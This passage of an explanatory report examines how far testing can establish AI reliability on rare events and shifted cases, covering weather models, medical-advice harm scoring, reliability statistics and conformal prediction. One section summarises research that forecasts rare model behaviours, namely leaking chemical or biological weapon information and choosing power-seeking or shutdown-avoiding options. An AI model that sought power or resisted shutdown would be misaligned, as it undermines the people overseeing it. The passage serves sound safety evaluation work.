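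| Forecast | Improvement in Brier score over the raw physics ensemble, records three days ahead | Share of records hotter than every forecast in the ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| WeatherNext 2 | 24% | 9–17% |
| WeatherGen | 21% | 11–21% |
| Physics ensemble, corrected | 14% | 9–16% |
| Physics ensemble, raw | – | 39–45% |

The ranges in the last column cover the different lead times. The raw physics ensemble missed far more records than the AI models. The simple correction removed that gap, so much of the problem was that the ensemble's simulations were too similar to one another. But the corrected ensemble forecast too many records, and only 72 occurred for every 100 it predicted. The AI models' probabilities were close to the actual frequency, with 94 to 97 records occurring for every 100 predicted. This is why the AI models still have better Brier scores, which count false alarms as well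 as misses.

These results cover only heat in a single year, and they too depend on the scoring data. The main comparison used the Centre's estimate, and developers had adjusted both AI models to that estimate. It has 795,818 heat records for 2022 and ERA5 has 622,799, but they share only 317,268. The AI models' advantage shrank when they were scored against ERA5, and the physics ensemble was better on records at some lead times. In a more independent check against thermometer readings from 5,778 weather stations, the AI models improved on the physics ensemble's Brier score for records by 7% to 19%. Even so, 50–52% of the station records were hotter than every forecast in the AI ensembles, compared with 62–63% for the physics ensemble.

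Van Velthoven and colleagues extended the comparison to cold and wind with four probabilistic AI models, also in 2022. Their score covers both whether a record is broken and by how much. Two days ahead, the AI models scored 18–34% better than the physics ensemble on heat and 34–41% better on cold, measured against ERA5. Three also did 16–19% better on wind, while the fourth, a small version of a larger model, did 29% worse. Ten days ahead, the gains on heat shrank to 2–10%.

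A better score on rare extremes can come from fewer false alarms or from better forecasts of the records that do occur. About 99% of WeatherNext 2's improvement on heat records two days ahead came from cases where no record occurred. The physics ensemble predicted heat that would break records by a very wide margin about eight times too often. When such records did fall, three of the four AI models did worse than the ensemble, but there were only 28 of these cases, some probably from the same heatwave. For extreme cold, all four AI models did better than the ensemble on the records that occurred. A city that would suffer far more from an unannounced heatwave than from a needless warning should therefore look at misses and false alarms separately and weigh each by the harm it would cause there.

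So in 2022 a forecaster had good reason to prefer the new AI models for record heat, but less reason to prefer them for wind. Neither team tested the models on tropical cyclones or on rainfall heavier than any in the training data.

### Scoring medical advice by its harm

Medical researchers have tried to include the harm from errors in the score. *First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025) tests AI on 100 cases that resemble real requests by general doctors for a specialist's advice. The team listed 4,249 actions a doctor might take across these cases, and three physicians rated each from 1 to 9. An AI made a severe error if it recommended an action rated 1 or left out one rated 9, provided the three physicians agreed.

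The combined score gives mild, moderate and severe errors weights of 1, 8 and 24. The team chose these weights because the ranking of the AIs was stable around them, so they are not an estimate of how much worse severe harm is for patients. The weight on severe errors can still change whether a clinic should defer. With *K* at 24, the clinic's AI has a loss of 33 per 1,000 scans, against 50 for a doctor who makes no severe errors, so the clinic should defer to the AI, but with *K* at 60 it should not.

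Wu and colleagues tested 20 widely used language models and four medical tools that look up published sources before answering. Individual systems made potentially severe errors in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, such as failing to mention a vital test. Every system's score also fell when physicians changed case details that should not have affected the advice, which is the kind of unevenness that Gans describes.

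These rates look alarming for tools that do very well on medical exams, but the alternatives also carry a risk of severe harm. Doing nothing would have risked severe harm in 37% of the cases. In a randomised study, 101 general physicians each worked through six cases, with and without AI. They scored higher with AI, though still below many of the AIs working alone. This comparison used the combined score, which mixes severe and mild errors, so it does not give the physicians' severe error rate, which is needed for the break-even calculation.

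The rates also depend on treating the AI's answer as complete. The program that graded the answers often counted an action as missing when the AI only implied it. Many of the omissions concerned counselling or follow-up, which a doctor might well provide without a reminder. Wu and colleagues warn against reading the figures as rates of harm in real clinics.

Panels of physicians are slow and expensive, so *No-Harm-Jury* (Puertas Gallardo and Ceresa, 2026) replaces them with AIs. One language model answered 3,000 questions from three medical question sets, and five models acted as jurors, rating the 2,849 usable answers for seven kinds of harm, including false information, loss of privacy and needless expense. An answer counted as critical if the median rating for any one kind reached 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. In the three question sets, 2.9%, 9.0% and 13.4% of the answers were critical.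 The jurors' scores differed greatly, and one juror was the model that had written the answers. The designers used their own judgement to set the weights that combine the seven ratings into an overall score, and they recommend that clinicians and ethicists check those weights. The method can rank many answers cheaply, but it is weak evidence about how often patients would come to harm.

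## How much testing shows that severe errors are rare enough?

The clinic's choice can depend on whether the AI's severe error rate is 0.1% or 0.2%. Suppose the clinic tests the AI on 1,000 scans and it misses no cancers. An AI that misses one cancer per 1,000 scans on average has a 37% chance of this result, and one that misses two has a 14% chance, so the test doesn't rule out either rate.

### The rule of three

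If an AI makes a severe error on each scan with probability *p*, and the scans are independent, the chance of *n* scans in a row without a severe error is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which that chance is 5%, since a higher *p* would make such a run even less likely. Taking natural logarithms of (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −3, and because ln(1 − *p*) is close to −*p* when *p* is small, *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 1,000 scans without a severe error, the bound is 0.3%. Lowering it to one in a million takes about 3 million such scans, drawn from the conditions in which the clinic will use the AI.

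Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended this rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths in series of new keyhole operations. Their paper, *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, credits the rule to the statistician James Hanley and applies it to series of more than 30 patients. By this rule, 50 operations without a death are compatible with a death rate as high as 6%.

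An AI's severe error rate has to be well below the bound for it to have a good chance of passing a test that allows no severe errors. The clinic would need 6,000 scans without a severe error to show that the AI's rate is below the doctor's 0.05%. An AI with half the doctor's rate would pass that test only 22% of the time.

The bound is also a poor number to use in a decision, because expected loss depends on the average of the plausible severe error rates, not the highest. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* warns that people who adopt the bound to be cautious may find that it backfires in later calculations. At a rate of 0.3%, the clinic should defer to the AI only if a missed cancer is less than 17 times as bad as an ordinary error, so it would reject the AI if a missed cancer were 50 times as bad. For someone who began by thinking every rate equally likely, the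 average after 1,000 clean scans is about 0.1%. The threshold is then 81 times, and the clinic would accept the AI. Another standard starting point, which puts more weight on rates near zero, gives an average of 0.05%. That equals the doctor's rate, so the clinic should defer however bad a missed cancer is. The paper advises starting from what is already known, which here might be the record of similar AIs.

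### After a failure or an update

Suppose the AI makes one severe error in 3 million scans. The chance of at most one error in *n* scans is about (1 + *np*)e^(−*np*), which falls to 5% when *np* is 4.74. The upper bound on *p* is now 4.74/*n*, or 1.6 in a million. To bring the bound back to one in a million, the clinic needs 4.74 million scans in total with no second error.

This assumes that nobody changes the AI. Developers usually try to fix errors they find, and a fix may introduce a new fault. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, point out that there is no limit to how much a bad fix can increase the failure rate. The only way they see to gain confidence in a fixed program is to run it for a long time without a failure from the fix.

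Fixes also bring diminishing returns, because the faults that cause the most failures tend to appear first. Littlewood and Strigini give test data from a command and control system. Between the 40th failure and the 130th, total testing time rose nearly twelvefold, from 6,380 to 74,364 units, but the estimated average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold, from 289 to 1,054.

Updating an AI raises the same problem, since the new version can get answers wrong that the old version got right. If the AI gives yes-or-no answers and the clinic has kept its test scans, the clinic can easily run the new version on them. The result means less if the developers trained the new version on those scans or chose it because it did well on them, and then the clinic needs new scans. A self-driving car cannot repeat its old test miles this way, because a different decision changes what happens next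 on the road.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

The standard for the most critical systems on passenger aircraft is less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini cite an estimate that a fleet of 1,000 aircraft meeting this standard would still have about a one in ten chance of such a failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

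If someone with no prior opinion about a program watches it run for *t₀* hours without failing, they should put the chance that it will run for another *t* hours without failing at *t₀*/(*t₀* + *t*). The chance that it will run for as long again is therefore 50%, and reaching those odds for a billion more hours would take a billion hours of testing, or about 114,000 years. By the same formula, a clinic that has seen 1,000 scans without an error can be 95% confident only that the next 52 will also be free of errors.

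Strong evidence from other sources can justify claiming more, but Littlewood and Strigini think the evidence available is usually weak. For example, if a developer's ten earlier systems all met the standard and nothing else is known, the chance that the next will meet it is 11 in 12. Even that figure assumes the new system is similar to the old ones, and Littlewood and Strigini know of no convincing way to measure similarity between software systems.

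*The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, by the NASA engineers Butler and Finelli, examines two possible shortcuts. One is to plot how the failure rate falls as developers remove bugs, then extend the curve. In one program, removing six bugs cut the rate to about one failure per 1,300 inputs. The curve implied that developers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

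The other shortcut is to have three separately written programs vote on each answer. If each fails once in 10,000 hours and they fail independently, two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. But if joint failures actually happen once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing would probably not include one, and engineers who assumed independence would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than 300. A clinic also assumes independence if it multiplies the AI's rate of missed cancers by the doctor's to estimate how often both will miss one.

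*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies similar arithmetic to self-driving cars. In 2013, there were 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes for every 100 million miles driven in the US. The table gives the miles a self-driving fleet would have to drive to show three things with 95% confidence.

| What the test must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
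|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than human drivers', if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's rate to within 20%, if it is close to human drivers' | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate below human drivers', if it is truly 20% lower (80% chance of success) | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years for the 275 million miles and about 500 years for the 11 billion. If the fleet had only 5% fewer deaths than human drivers, showing the difference would take 215 billion miles. A company with 10,000 cars could drive 275 million miles in about six weeks at the same pace, but it would have to put the cars on the road before it had the evidence. Kalra and Paddock therefore recommend pilot studies and regulations designed to change as evidence comes in.

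*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post by a co-author of a later reanalysis, objects that Kalra and Paddock consider only the miles a car has driven. Developers take many precautions when they build an autonomous car, so the useful question is how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. The post concedes that strong claims are still hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on that earlier confidence.

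### When testing is enough

All these calculations concern systems that must almost never fail. Littlewood and Strigini note that a moderately dependable surgical robot could often reduce risk, because human surgery is quite failure-prone. In the clinic, the AI only has to do better than the doctor, which a test of thousands of scans can address. The clinic can also arrange its work so that safety does not depend on the AI alone. British nuclear guidelines took this approach by telling designers never to assume that safety-critical software fails less than once in 10,000 demands. Showing a rate that low takes about 30,000 trials without a failure.

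Testing is also more practical when engineers can run a system much faster than it is used. Butler and Finelli calculate that a program that handles one input a day, but can be tested at a tenth of a second per input, could meet the aircraft standard after 1.3 years of testing. They regard such systems as exceptions in their field. Many AIs that give advice are closer to this case than a flight computer is. For example, a computer can read scans much faster than patients arrive. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014) likewise argues that engineers can measure software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case.

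Finding out whether each answer was right is harder. At one minute per scan, a doctor would need about 25 working years to check 3 million. A doctor who errs on 5% of scans also cannot show that an AI errs on only one in a million, so the clinic would need biopsies or years of follow-up.

### Forecasting rare behaviour from small tests

A language model may answer a thousand test questions safely and still give a dangerous answer once millions of people use it. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) try to predict such failures by measuring how close each test query came to causing one. Their method has five steps.

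1. Draw a set of test queries, say 1,000, from the same source as the queries expected in use.
2. For each query, estimate the probability *p* that the model's response will show the unwanted behaviour. If the behaviour is one specific text, the model's own word probabilities give *p* directly. Otherwise the tester samples many responses and counts.
3. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), which rises with *p* and spreads out very small probabilities.
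4. Take the ten highest scores. About one query in 1,000 scores as high as the top one, two in 1,000 as high as the second, and so on. Plot the logarithms of these shares against the scores and fit a straight line.
5. Extend the line to a share of one in 100,000, read off the score, and convert it back to a probability. This is the forecast for the riskiest of 100,000 queries.

The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with the largest of many random values. Under fairly general conditions, these largest values follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel distribution, in which the share of queries scoring above a high threshold falls exponentially as the threshold rises.

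Suppose the riskiest query in 100 has a *p* of 10⁻⁶ and the riskiest in 1,000 has a *p* of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and a straight-line forecast shrinks it by another third with each tenfold increase in queries. The forecast *p* is then about 10⁻²·⁷, or one in 460, for the riskiest query in 10,000, and about one in 60 for the riskiest in 100,000. A test that took one response to each of the 1,000 queries would almost certainly have found nothing.

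To check the method, Jones and colleagues had a model write 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. The queries were meant to elicit information about making or handling the substance. For four of Anthropic's Claude models, they used sets of 100 to 1,000 queries to forecast how risky the riskiest of 10,000 to 90,000 queries would be. The forecasts were wrong by an average of 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores. The forecasts were within a factor of ten 72% of the time, and 86% of the time when predicting 90,000 queries from 900. About a third were too low, which is the more dangerous mistake, compared with 72% for the simpler method.

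Jones and colleagues also wrote 100,000 sets of instructions assigning a model to different jobs, and forecast how likely the model was to choose options such as gaining power or avoiding shutdown in multiple-choice questions. The forecasts were off by 0.05 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error rose to 0.14 on questions where no set of instructions in the test set had made the bad choice more likely than not, which are the questions where a developer most needs a forecast.

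An estimate that is off by a factor of 50 can still distinguish a one-in-a-million risk from a one-in-a-hundred risk, but it is far too imprecise to settle the clinic's choice, which could change if the severe error rate doubled.

The forecasts also depend on the line staying straight beyond the data. Jones and colleagues checked this on query sets up to a thousand times larger than the test, and think forecasting for billions of queries would need only slightly more extrapolation. Butler and Finelli saw little reason to expect a model that fits moderate failure rates to fit extremely low ones, and their warning applies here. Suppose one query in 50,000 uses a phrasing that completely defeats the model's safety training. A test of 1,000 queries would have only a 2% chance of including one, and a line fitted to ordinary queries would not reveal it.

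Jones and colleagues drew both the test queries and the later queries from the same pool, so their results do not cover cases where the kind of query changes. They acknowledge that people may use a model in new ways and that attackers may adapt their queries to it.

### Newer methods

Other researchers have since tried to produce rare failures deliberately and then correct for having done so. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) does this for one query at a time by altering the model's internal activity to create an unsafe version. It then weights each harmful response by the real model's probability of producing it divided by the unsafe version's. If half the unsafe version's responses are harmful, and the real model is on average 5,000 times less likely to give them, the real model's rate is one in 10,000. The paper reports estimating rates of about that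 size from 500 samples, whereas ordinary sampling would take 30,000 responses with no harmful ones just to show that the rate is below that level. The estimate will be too low if the unsafe version never produces some kind of harm that the real model can, and a rate for one query does not reflect how often people will ask it.

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) covers whole sets of prompts. Its method, RARETRAP, provokes responses that use extreme amounts of resources, then estimates how often they would occur under a specified distribution of prompts. Across ten open-weight models (ones whose parameters anyone can download) and two leading commercial ones, the estimates varied substantially with the model and the choice of prompts. Neither paper's results confirm the straight line that Jones and colleagues rely on.

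### A bound for stated conditions

The rule of three bounds the error rate only under the conditions of the test. Littlewood and Strigini describe a cautious way to allow for other conditions: estimate how often an assumption will fail, and count every such case as a system failure. Suppose the clinic has tested 3 million scans without a severe error, but 0.1% of its future scans will come from a machine that was not in the test. Its bound for all patients is then about one in 1,000, however many more scans it collects from the old machines. If an attacker chooses the scans, the share from outside the test could be 100%. To keep the bound near one in a million, the clinic would have to show that unfamiliar scans are about that rare, which would itself take about 3 million scans.

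## What happens to accuracy when new cases differ from the tested ones?

A clinic changes the cases its AI handles when it opens a children's ward, replaces its scanner or adopts a new definition of a tumour. All three are distribution shifts, but they affect accuracy in different ways.

The children's ward changes the mix of cases. If the test included enough children, the clinic can work out the new average from the old results, as it could for patients with implants. The scanner changes how the images look but not the right answer for each patient, and the clinic can't tell from results on the old machine how the AI will do on the new images. The new definition changes which answer is right for the same image. If pathologists decide that a slow-growing lesion no longer counts as cancer, the AI will go on reporting it as cancer, and its good record on such scans becomes misleading.

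The probability of meeting input *x* with right answer *y* is P(*x*) × P(*y* | *x*). The ward and the scanner change P(*x*), and the new definition changes P(*y* | *x*). The ward differs from the scanner only in that the test included inputs like the ward's but none like the scanner's.

A single change in the cases can affect different measures of accuracy differently. Suppose an AI detects 90% of cancers and raises a false alarm on 5% of healthy patients. In a hospital where 10% of patients have cancer, two-thirds of its alarms are right. In a screening programme where 1% have cancer, only about 15% are right, even though its detection and false-alarm rates are the same.

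### How many unfamiliar cases it takes

Suppose the clinic's AI is right on 99% of familiar scans and 60% of unfamiliar ones. If a share *u* of the scans is unfamiliar, the AI's average accuracy is 99% − 39% × *u*. The table compares the AI with a doctor who is right 95% of the time on every kind of scan, and with one whose accuracy falls to 75% on unfamiliar scans.

| Unfamiliar share | AI | Steady doctor | Doctor who falls to 75% |
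|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 99.0% | 95.0% | 95.0% |
| 1% | 98.6% | 95.0% | 94.8% |
| 10% | 95.1% | 95.0% | 93.0% |
| 20% | 91.2% | 95.0% | 91.0% |
| 30% | 87.3% | 95.0% | 89.0% |

The steady doctor becomes more accurate than the AI when about 10% of scans are unfamiliar, and the other doctor does when about 21% are. If 20% of scans are unfamiliar, the clinic's choice therefore depends on how well its doctors read those scans, which their overall record does not show.

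If 1% of the scans in a test were unfamiliar, the AI would score 98.6%, which would give little reason to worry. If the clinic could reliably tell the two kinds of scan apart, it could give the unfamiliar ones to the steady doctor and the rest to the AI. With 20% of scans unfamiliar, the clinic would then be right 98.2% of the time, more often than the doctor or the AI alone.

### Cyclones missing from the training data

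Researchers can seldom be sure which cases were missing from an AI's training data. This is easier with weather models, because a team can remove a class of storm from the historical record and retrain the model. In *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) did this with FourCastNet, an AI weather model. A "gray swan" is a physically possible event that is absent from the training data.

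Cyclones are stronger when the air pressure at their centre is lower. Sun and colleagues removed every training sample in which pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals (hPa), which roughly eliminated storms of Category 3 to 5 on the five-step scale. They also made training sets that lacked strong storms in only one ocean, and a control set that lacked a random quarter of the samples but kept the strong storms. They trained five copies of the model on each set and tested them on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023.

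| Training data, 1979–2015 | Forecasts of Category 5 cyclones |
|---|---|
| Complete | Fairly good, though somewhat too weak |
| No random quarter, all strong storms kept | About the same |
| No strong storms anywhere | Much too weak, with pressure barely below 980 hPa |
| No strong storms in the Western Pacific | Strengthening in every Western Pacific storm; as good as the complete version for 3 of 13 |
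| No strong storms in the North Atlantic | Strengthening in every North Atlantic storm |

The version trained without strong storms matched the complete version on global weather, cyclone paths, and Category 1 and 2 storms, so those scores alone gave no reason to prefer either. In 2023, Hurricane Lee's winds rose by 85 miles per hour in a day. Nearly all the complete version's forecasts had Lee reaching Category 5, while all the forecasts from the version trained without strong storms had it weakening at first and staying at about Category 3 for five days. When Sun and colleagues started forecasts from a storm already stronger than any this version had been trained on, it again predicted that the storm would weaken towards the range in its training data.

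Training on cyclones from another ocean helped because cyclones in the Atlantic and Pacific work in much the same way. Low-pressure examples did not help by themselves, since even without strong tropical storms the training data contained plenty of storms below 988 hPa outside the tropics. Those storms draw their energy from contrasts between warm and cold air, while tropical cyclones draw theirs from heat released by condensing water vapour, so wind and pressure are related differently in the two.

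Sun and colleagues tested only one AI model and one kind of storm. They expect similar results from other models because these models learn in similar ways.

### Rain in Dubai

In April 2024, a storm dropped 144 mm of rain on Dubai Airport in 24 hours, about a year and a half's worth, according to *Unprecedented rainfall in the United Arab Emirates* (Magnusson, Hewson and Chevallier). *Predicting Beyond Training Data via Extrapolation versus Translocation* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues, 2025) examined how GraphCast and Fuxi had handled the storm, without removing anything from their training data. In ERA5, the source of that data, 12-hour rainfall averaged over a box 100 km wide around Dubai peaked at 60 mm during the storm, compared with a maximum of 33 mm in the training period.

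GraphCast forecast 55 mm of rain for Dubai five days ahead. Fuxi got the timing and place right but forecast only about 25 mm. A model could predict a local record by extrapolating from weaker storms in the same place, or by applying what it learned from equally strong storms elsewhere, which Sun and colleagues call translocation. They favour translocation as the explanation for GraphCast's forecast, because the training data included many similar storms with as much rain or more in other parts of the Northern Hemisphere, and because the model's forecast for Dubai responds to conditions across much of the globe.

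This evidence is indirect because the direct test, retraining GraphCast without those other storms, was too expensive. The cyclone experiment is stronger evidence for translocation because the team controlled what each version was trained on. The Dubai case also doesn't show that AI did better than physics, since the European Centre's physics-based model predicted the storm fairly accurately too.

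Checking each variable separately would have missed what was new about the storm. Near the ground, neither the northward wind nor the humidity was unprecedented for Dubai, but together they carried more moisture north than any earlier weather there. The combination did have precedents elsewhere in the hemisphere, so whether the storm counts as out-of-distribution depends on whether it is compared with past weather in Dubai or across the hemisphere.

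AI models can also forecast an event poorly when their training data includes similar events. GraphCast's training data included storms with up to 126 mm of rain in 12 hours, but its five-day forecasts for five similar later storms, which each brought more than 90 mm, peaked between 30 and 60 mm. Sun and colleagues attribute part of this shortfall to smoothing, because AI models tend to learn broad patterns better than fine detail. Fuxi's forecast for the Dubai storm rose from about 25 mm five days ahead to 44 mm one day ahead. The storm was equally rare in both cases, so most of the shortfall at five days probably came from smoothing.

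### Rare weather in newer tests

In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested newer, probabilistic AI models on tropical cyclones. The best of them, FGN, predicted the paths of about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025 better than the European Centre's physics-based ensemble. But FGN and another AI model, GenCast, still tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics ensemble's average error stayed within 10%. Strong storms had not been withheld from the AI models' training data, so the result concerns rare events rather than unseen ones.

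A model that is accurate on average can also do badly on one type of case. Pangu-Weather predicted cyclone paths from 2020 to 2024 better overall than physics-based models, but *AI Models Still Lag Behind Traditional Numerical Models in Predicting Sudden-Turning Typhoons* (2025) reports that it did worse than they did on the few storms that turned suddenly, such as Typhoon Khanun in 2023. *Comparing Data-Driven and Numerical Weather Prediction Forecasts of Extreme Weather* (Messori, Lau and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar result for forecasts more than two weeks ahead in the western United States. AI models did better than physics-based models on average, but made most of their worst forecasts during cold waves, which the physics-based models predicted reasonably well.

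Messori and colleagues reviewed 73 peer-reviewed papers and concluded that physics-based models keep an advantage on record-breaking weather, although the evidence is limited. Their review excludes preprints, such as the one in which Wessel and colleagues report that newer AI models forecast record heat better.

An AI that does poorly on extremes may still be useful for finding them. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) trained an AI on 100 years of weather simulated by a simple climate model and used it to estimate how often severe heatwaves would strike France and the American Midwest. The AI alone gave wrong frequencies even for heatwaves that recur about once a decade. The team then ran 400 copies of the climate model and used the AI only to decide which runs to duplicate and which to stop. The resulting frequencies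 were accurate for heatwaves as rare as one in 50,000 years. Here the AI only had to rank the runs by how likely they were to produce a severe heatwave, and the climate model simulated the heat.

### Medical AI and reworded questions

Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, reviewed seven studies covering 447,676 real breast screening examinations. They warn that an AI may make more errors when it is used on a new population, and that equipment updates can alter images in ways that people don't notice but that change the AI's output.

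Two of the studies, one in Germany and one in Spain, used the same version of a commercial AI called Transpara, which scores each mammogram from 1 to 10. Both treated scores above 7 as suspicious. The AI raised false alarms on 34% of examinations in the German study and 28% in the Spanish one. Of the cancers found at screening, it missed 9 of 114 in Germany and none of 98 in Spain. The studies involved different women, years and scanners, so we can't tell which of these differences mattered. The Spanish researchers followed patients for two years and found 13 more cancers that the AI had missed, all diagnosed between screening rounds. The German study had no such follow-up, so its count of misses is probably too low.

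A shift in the scores would have the same effect as a change of cutoff. Across the studies that Zeng and colleagues pooled, moving the cutoff from 3 to 9 reduced false alarms from 72% of examinations to 11%, but increased missed cancers from 0.02% of examinations to 0.12%. A scanner update that lowered every score slightly would lead a clinic to miss more cancers without anyone choosing that, and the clinic might welcome the drop in false alarms.

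Rewording a question without changing its right answer tests language models for the same weakness, which every system showed in the NOHARM test of medical advice. Comparing answers question by question is more informative than comparing averages. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 questions right in the original wording and 85 after rewording. It may have lost five correct answers, or lost 15 and gained 10, in which case a quarter of its answers depend on wording. The original wording can also overstate a model's accuracy if the questions were in its training data.

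### Letting the AI abstain

The clinic could have the AI pass a scan to the doctor whenever its confidence is below a cutoff, which is called abstention. If the clinic fixes the cutoff and then tests the AI on new scans, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the AI's error rate for the scans it answers.

The bound covers only scans like those in the test. An AI's confidence comes from the same training as its answers, so on an unfamiliar scan its confidence may be as unreliable as its answers. Forecasters often measure confidence by how closely many forecasts agree. In all 255 forecasts of Hurricane Lee from the models trained without strong storms, the hurricane weakened at first.

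### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

An out-of-distribution detector is a separate program that compares each new input with the training data and flags any that look unusual. The clinic can set it to flag, say, 5% of familiar scans and confirm that rate on test scans. There is no general guarantee of how many unfamiliar scans it will flag, because scans can be unfamiliar in endless ways. It also cannot detect a change in the definition of cancer, since the scans look the same as before.

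Suppose the detector flags 5% of familiar scans and 70% of unfamiliar ones, and the steady doctor reads every flagged scan. When 20% of scans are unfamiliar, the clinic makes about 41 errors per 1,000, compared with 88 for the AI alone and 50 for the doctor alone. At that share, the detector has to flag at least 57% of the unfamiliar scans for the clinic to do better than the doctor alone. When only 1% are unfamiliar, the clinic makes about 13 errors per 1,000, compared with 14 for the AI alone, and seven in eight flagged scans are false alarms. When none are unfamiliar, the detector adds two errors per 1,000, because the doctor is less accurate than the AI on the familiar scans it flags.

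### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction gives a list of possible answers with a guarantee that the list contains the right one a chosen share of the time, such as 99.9%.

1. Collect 999 scans that the AI did not train on and whose right answers are known.
2. Give each scan a score, which is the probability the AI assigned to everything except the right answer. If it gave the right answer 97%, the score is 3%.
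3. Find the highest of the 999 scores.
4. For a new scan, calculate the score each possible answer would have if it were right, and list every answer whose score is no higher than that maximum.

If the new scan comes from the same source as the others, the score of its right answer is equally likely to rank anywhere among the 1,000. The chance that it is higher than all 999 others is therefore at most one in 1,000. The clinic can accept the AI's answer when the list contains only one answer, and send the scan to the doctor when it contains both "tumour" and "no tumour". For a 95% guarantee, the clinic would use the 950th lowest score as the cutoff instead of the highest.

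The guarantee holds even if the AI is bad, but the lists will be long. If the AI gave the right answer a probability of 0.1% on one of the 999 scans, the maximum score is 99.9%, and almost every list will contain both answers. The guarantee is an average over all scans, so the lists could contain the right answer for nearly all ordinary patients but much less often for patients with implants.

Shift breaks the assumption that the new scan is equally likely to hold any rank. Suppose 20% of scans start coming from a new machine, and the list contains the right answer for only 70% of them. The clinic's lists will then omit the right answer on about 6% of all scans, 60 times the promised rate of 0.1%. If only the mix of cases has changed and the clinic knows the new shares, it can give more weight to test scans of the kinds that are now more common. It cannot do this for scans from a machine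 absent from the test. Reweighting also fails if the definition of cancer changes, because some of the old answers are then wrong.

### Checking a few new cases

The clinic can detect any of these changes if it finds out the right answers for some recent scans. Suppose it checks 100 randomly chosen scans and investigates if the AI got four or more wrong. If accuracy were still 99%, it would investigate needlessly about 2% of the time. If accuracy had dropped to 91.2%, it would investigate about 98% of the time. This check would usually miss a drop to 98.6%, and finding out the right answers may take months if they depend on how patients fare.

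Gao, Saar-Tsechansky and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Complementary Policies for Human-AI Teams*, used a small sample of this kind in an early attempt to combine deferral with detection. In their system, a router learns from past cases whether the AI or a person will do better on each new one. Because the router learns from the same old data as the AI, its choices also become unreliable on unfamiliar cases. They therefore added a detector that sends unusual cases to people, and used the sample of cases from the new conditions to set its sensitivity.

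In one test, an AI trained on handwritten digits had to read house numbers in street photographs. The score was one point per right answer, minus 0.05 points per decision by a person. The AI alone scored about 6,100, the router without the detector 19,900, and people alone 43,100. With the detector, the system matched the score of people alone because, based on the sample, it sent every image to a person. It also sent every case to a person in a test on sentences from biomedical articles, which used real people's answers. When the AI trained on street photographs and then read handwriting, the detector made almost no difference. In a simulation with a mild shift, the detector slightly lowered the score.

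So when the AI did badly, the system helped by no longer using it, which it could do because it had a sample of the new cases. In the digit test, Gao and colleagues simulated the people and assumed they were equally accurate on both kinds of image, but a clinic can't assume this about its doctors. Passing 100 unfamiliar scans from the AI to the steady doctor prevents 35 errors on average, but passing them to the doctor whose accuracy falls to 75% prevents only 15.

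## Can people tell when an AI aid is outside its competence?

Sending unfamiliar scans to a doctor helps only if someone recognises them as unfamiliar. In a clinic without an automatic detector, the doctor has to do this herself, following the AI on ordinary scans and her own judgement on unfamiliar ones. If she can't tell them apart and enough scans are unfamiliar, she would do better to ignore the AI.

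Unlike a detector, she can compare the AI's answer with her own opinion of the scan. If she and the AI err independently, they disagree on about 6% of familiar scans and 41% of unfamiliar ones, so a run of disagreements on scans from a new machine should make her suspicious. The comparison helps only if the AI's answer hasn't already changed her opinion.

### Two experiments from 2021

In *Understanding the Effect of Out-of-distribution Examples and Interactive Explanations*, Liu, Lai and Tan (2021) tested whether people can tell when an AI is outside its competence. They thought earlier experiments had favored the AI, because researchers usually split one set of cases at random into training and test cases, so the AI was not tested on anything unfamiliar. They therefore trained a simple AI on only some kinds of cases in each dataset and tested people on both the familiar and the unfamiliar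 kinds. Two tasks concerned criminal defendants, and the AI never trained on the youngest. In the third, guessing someone's profession from a short online biography, it never trained on the shortest biographies.

| Task | Unfamiliar cases | Familiar cases: AI / people alone | Unfamiliar cases: AI / people alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will the defendant break the terms of pretrial release? | Under 25 | 68.4% / 60.9% | 55.0% / 55.9% |
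| Will the defendant reoffend within two years? | Under 26 | 65.5% / 60.0% | 56.1% / 54.5% |
| Which of five professions does the person have? | Under 281 characters | 84.1% / 63.5% | 76.6% / 68.4% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy on the defendants. Each task had 1,296 online workers, who each judged ten familiar and ten unfamiliar cases. One group had no help. The others practised with the AI's predictions and explanations, and some also saw them while making their decisions. In the most elaborate version, participants could change a defendant's age or record and see the effect on the prediction.

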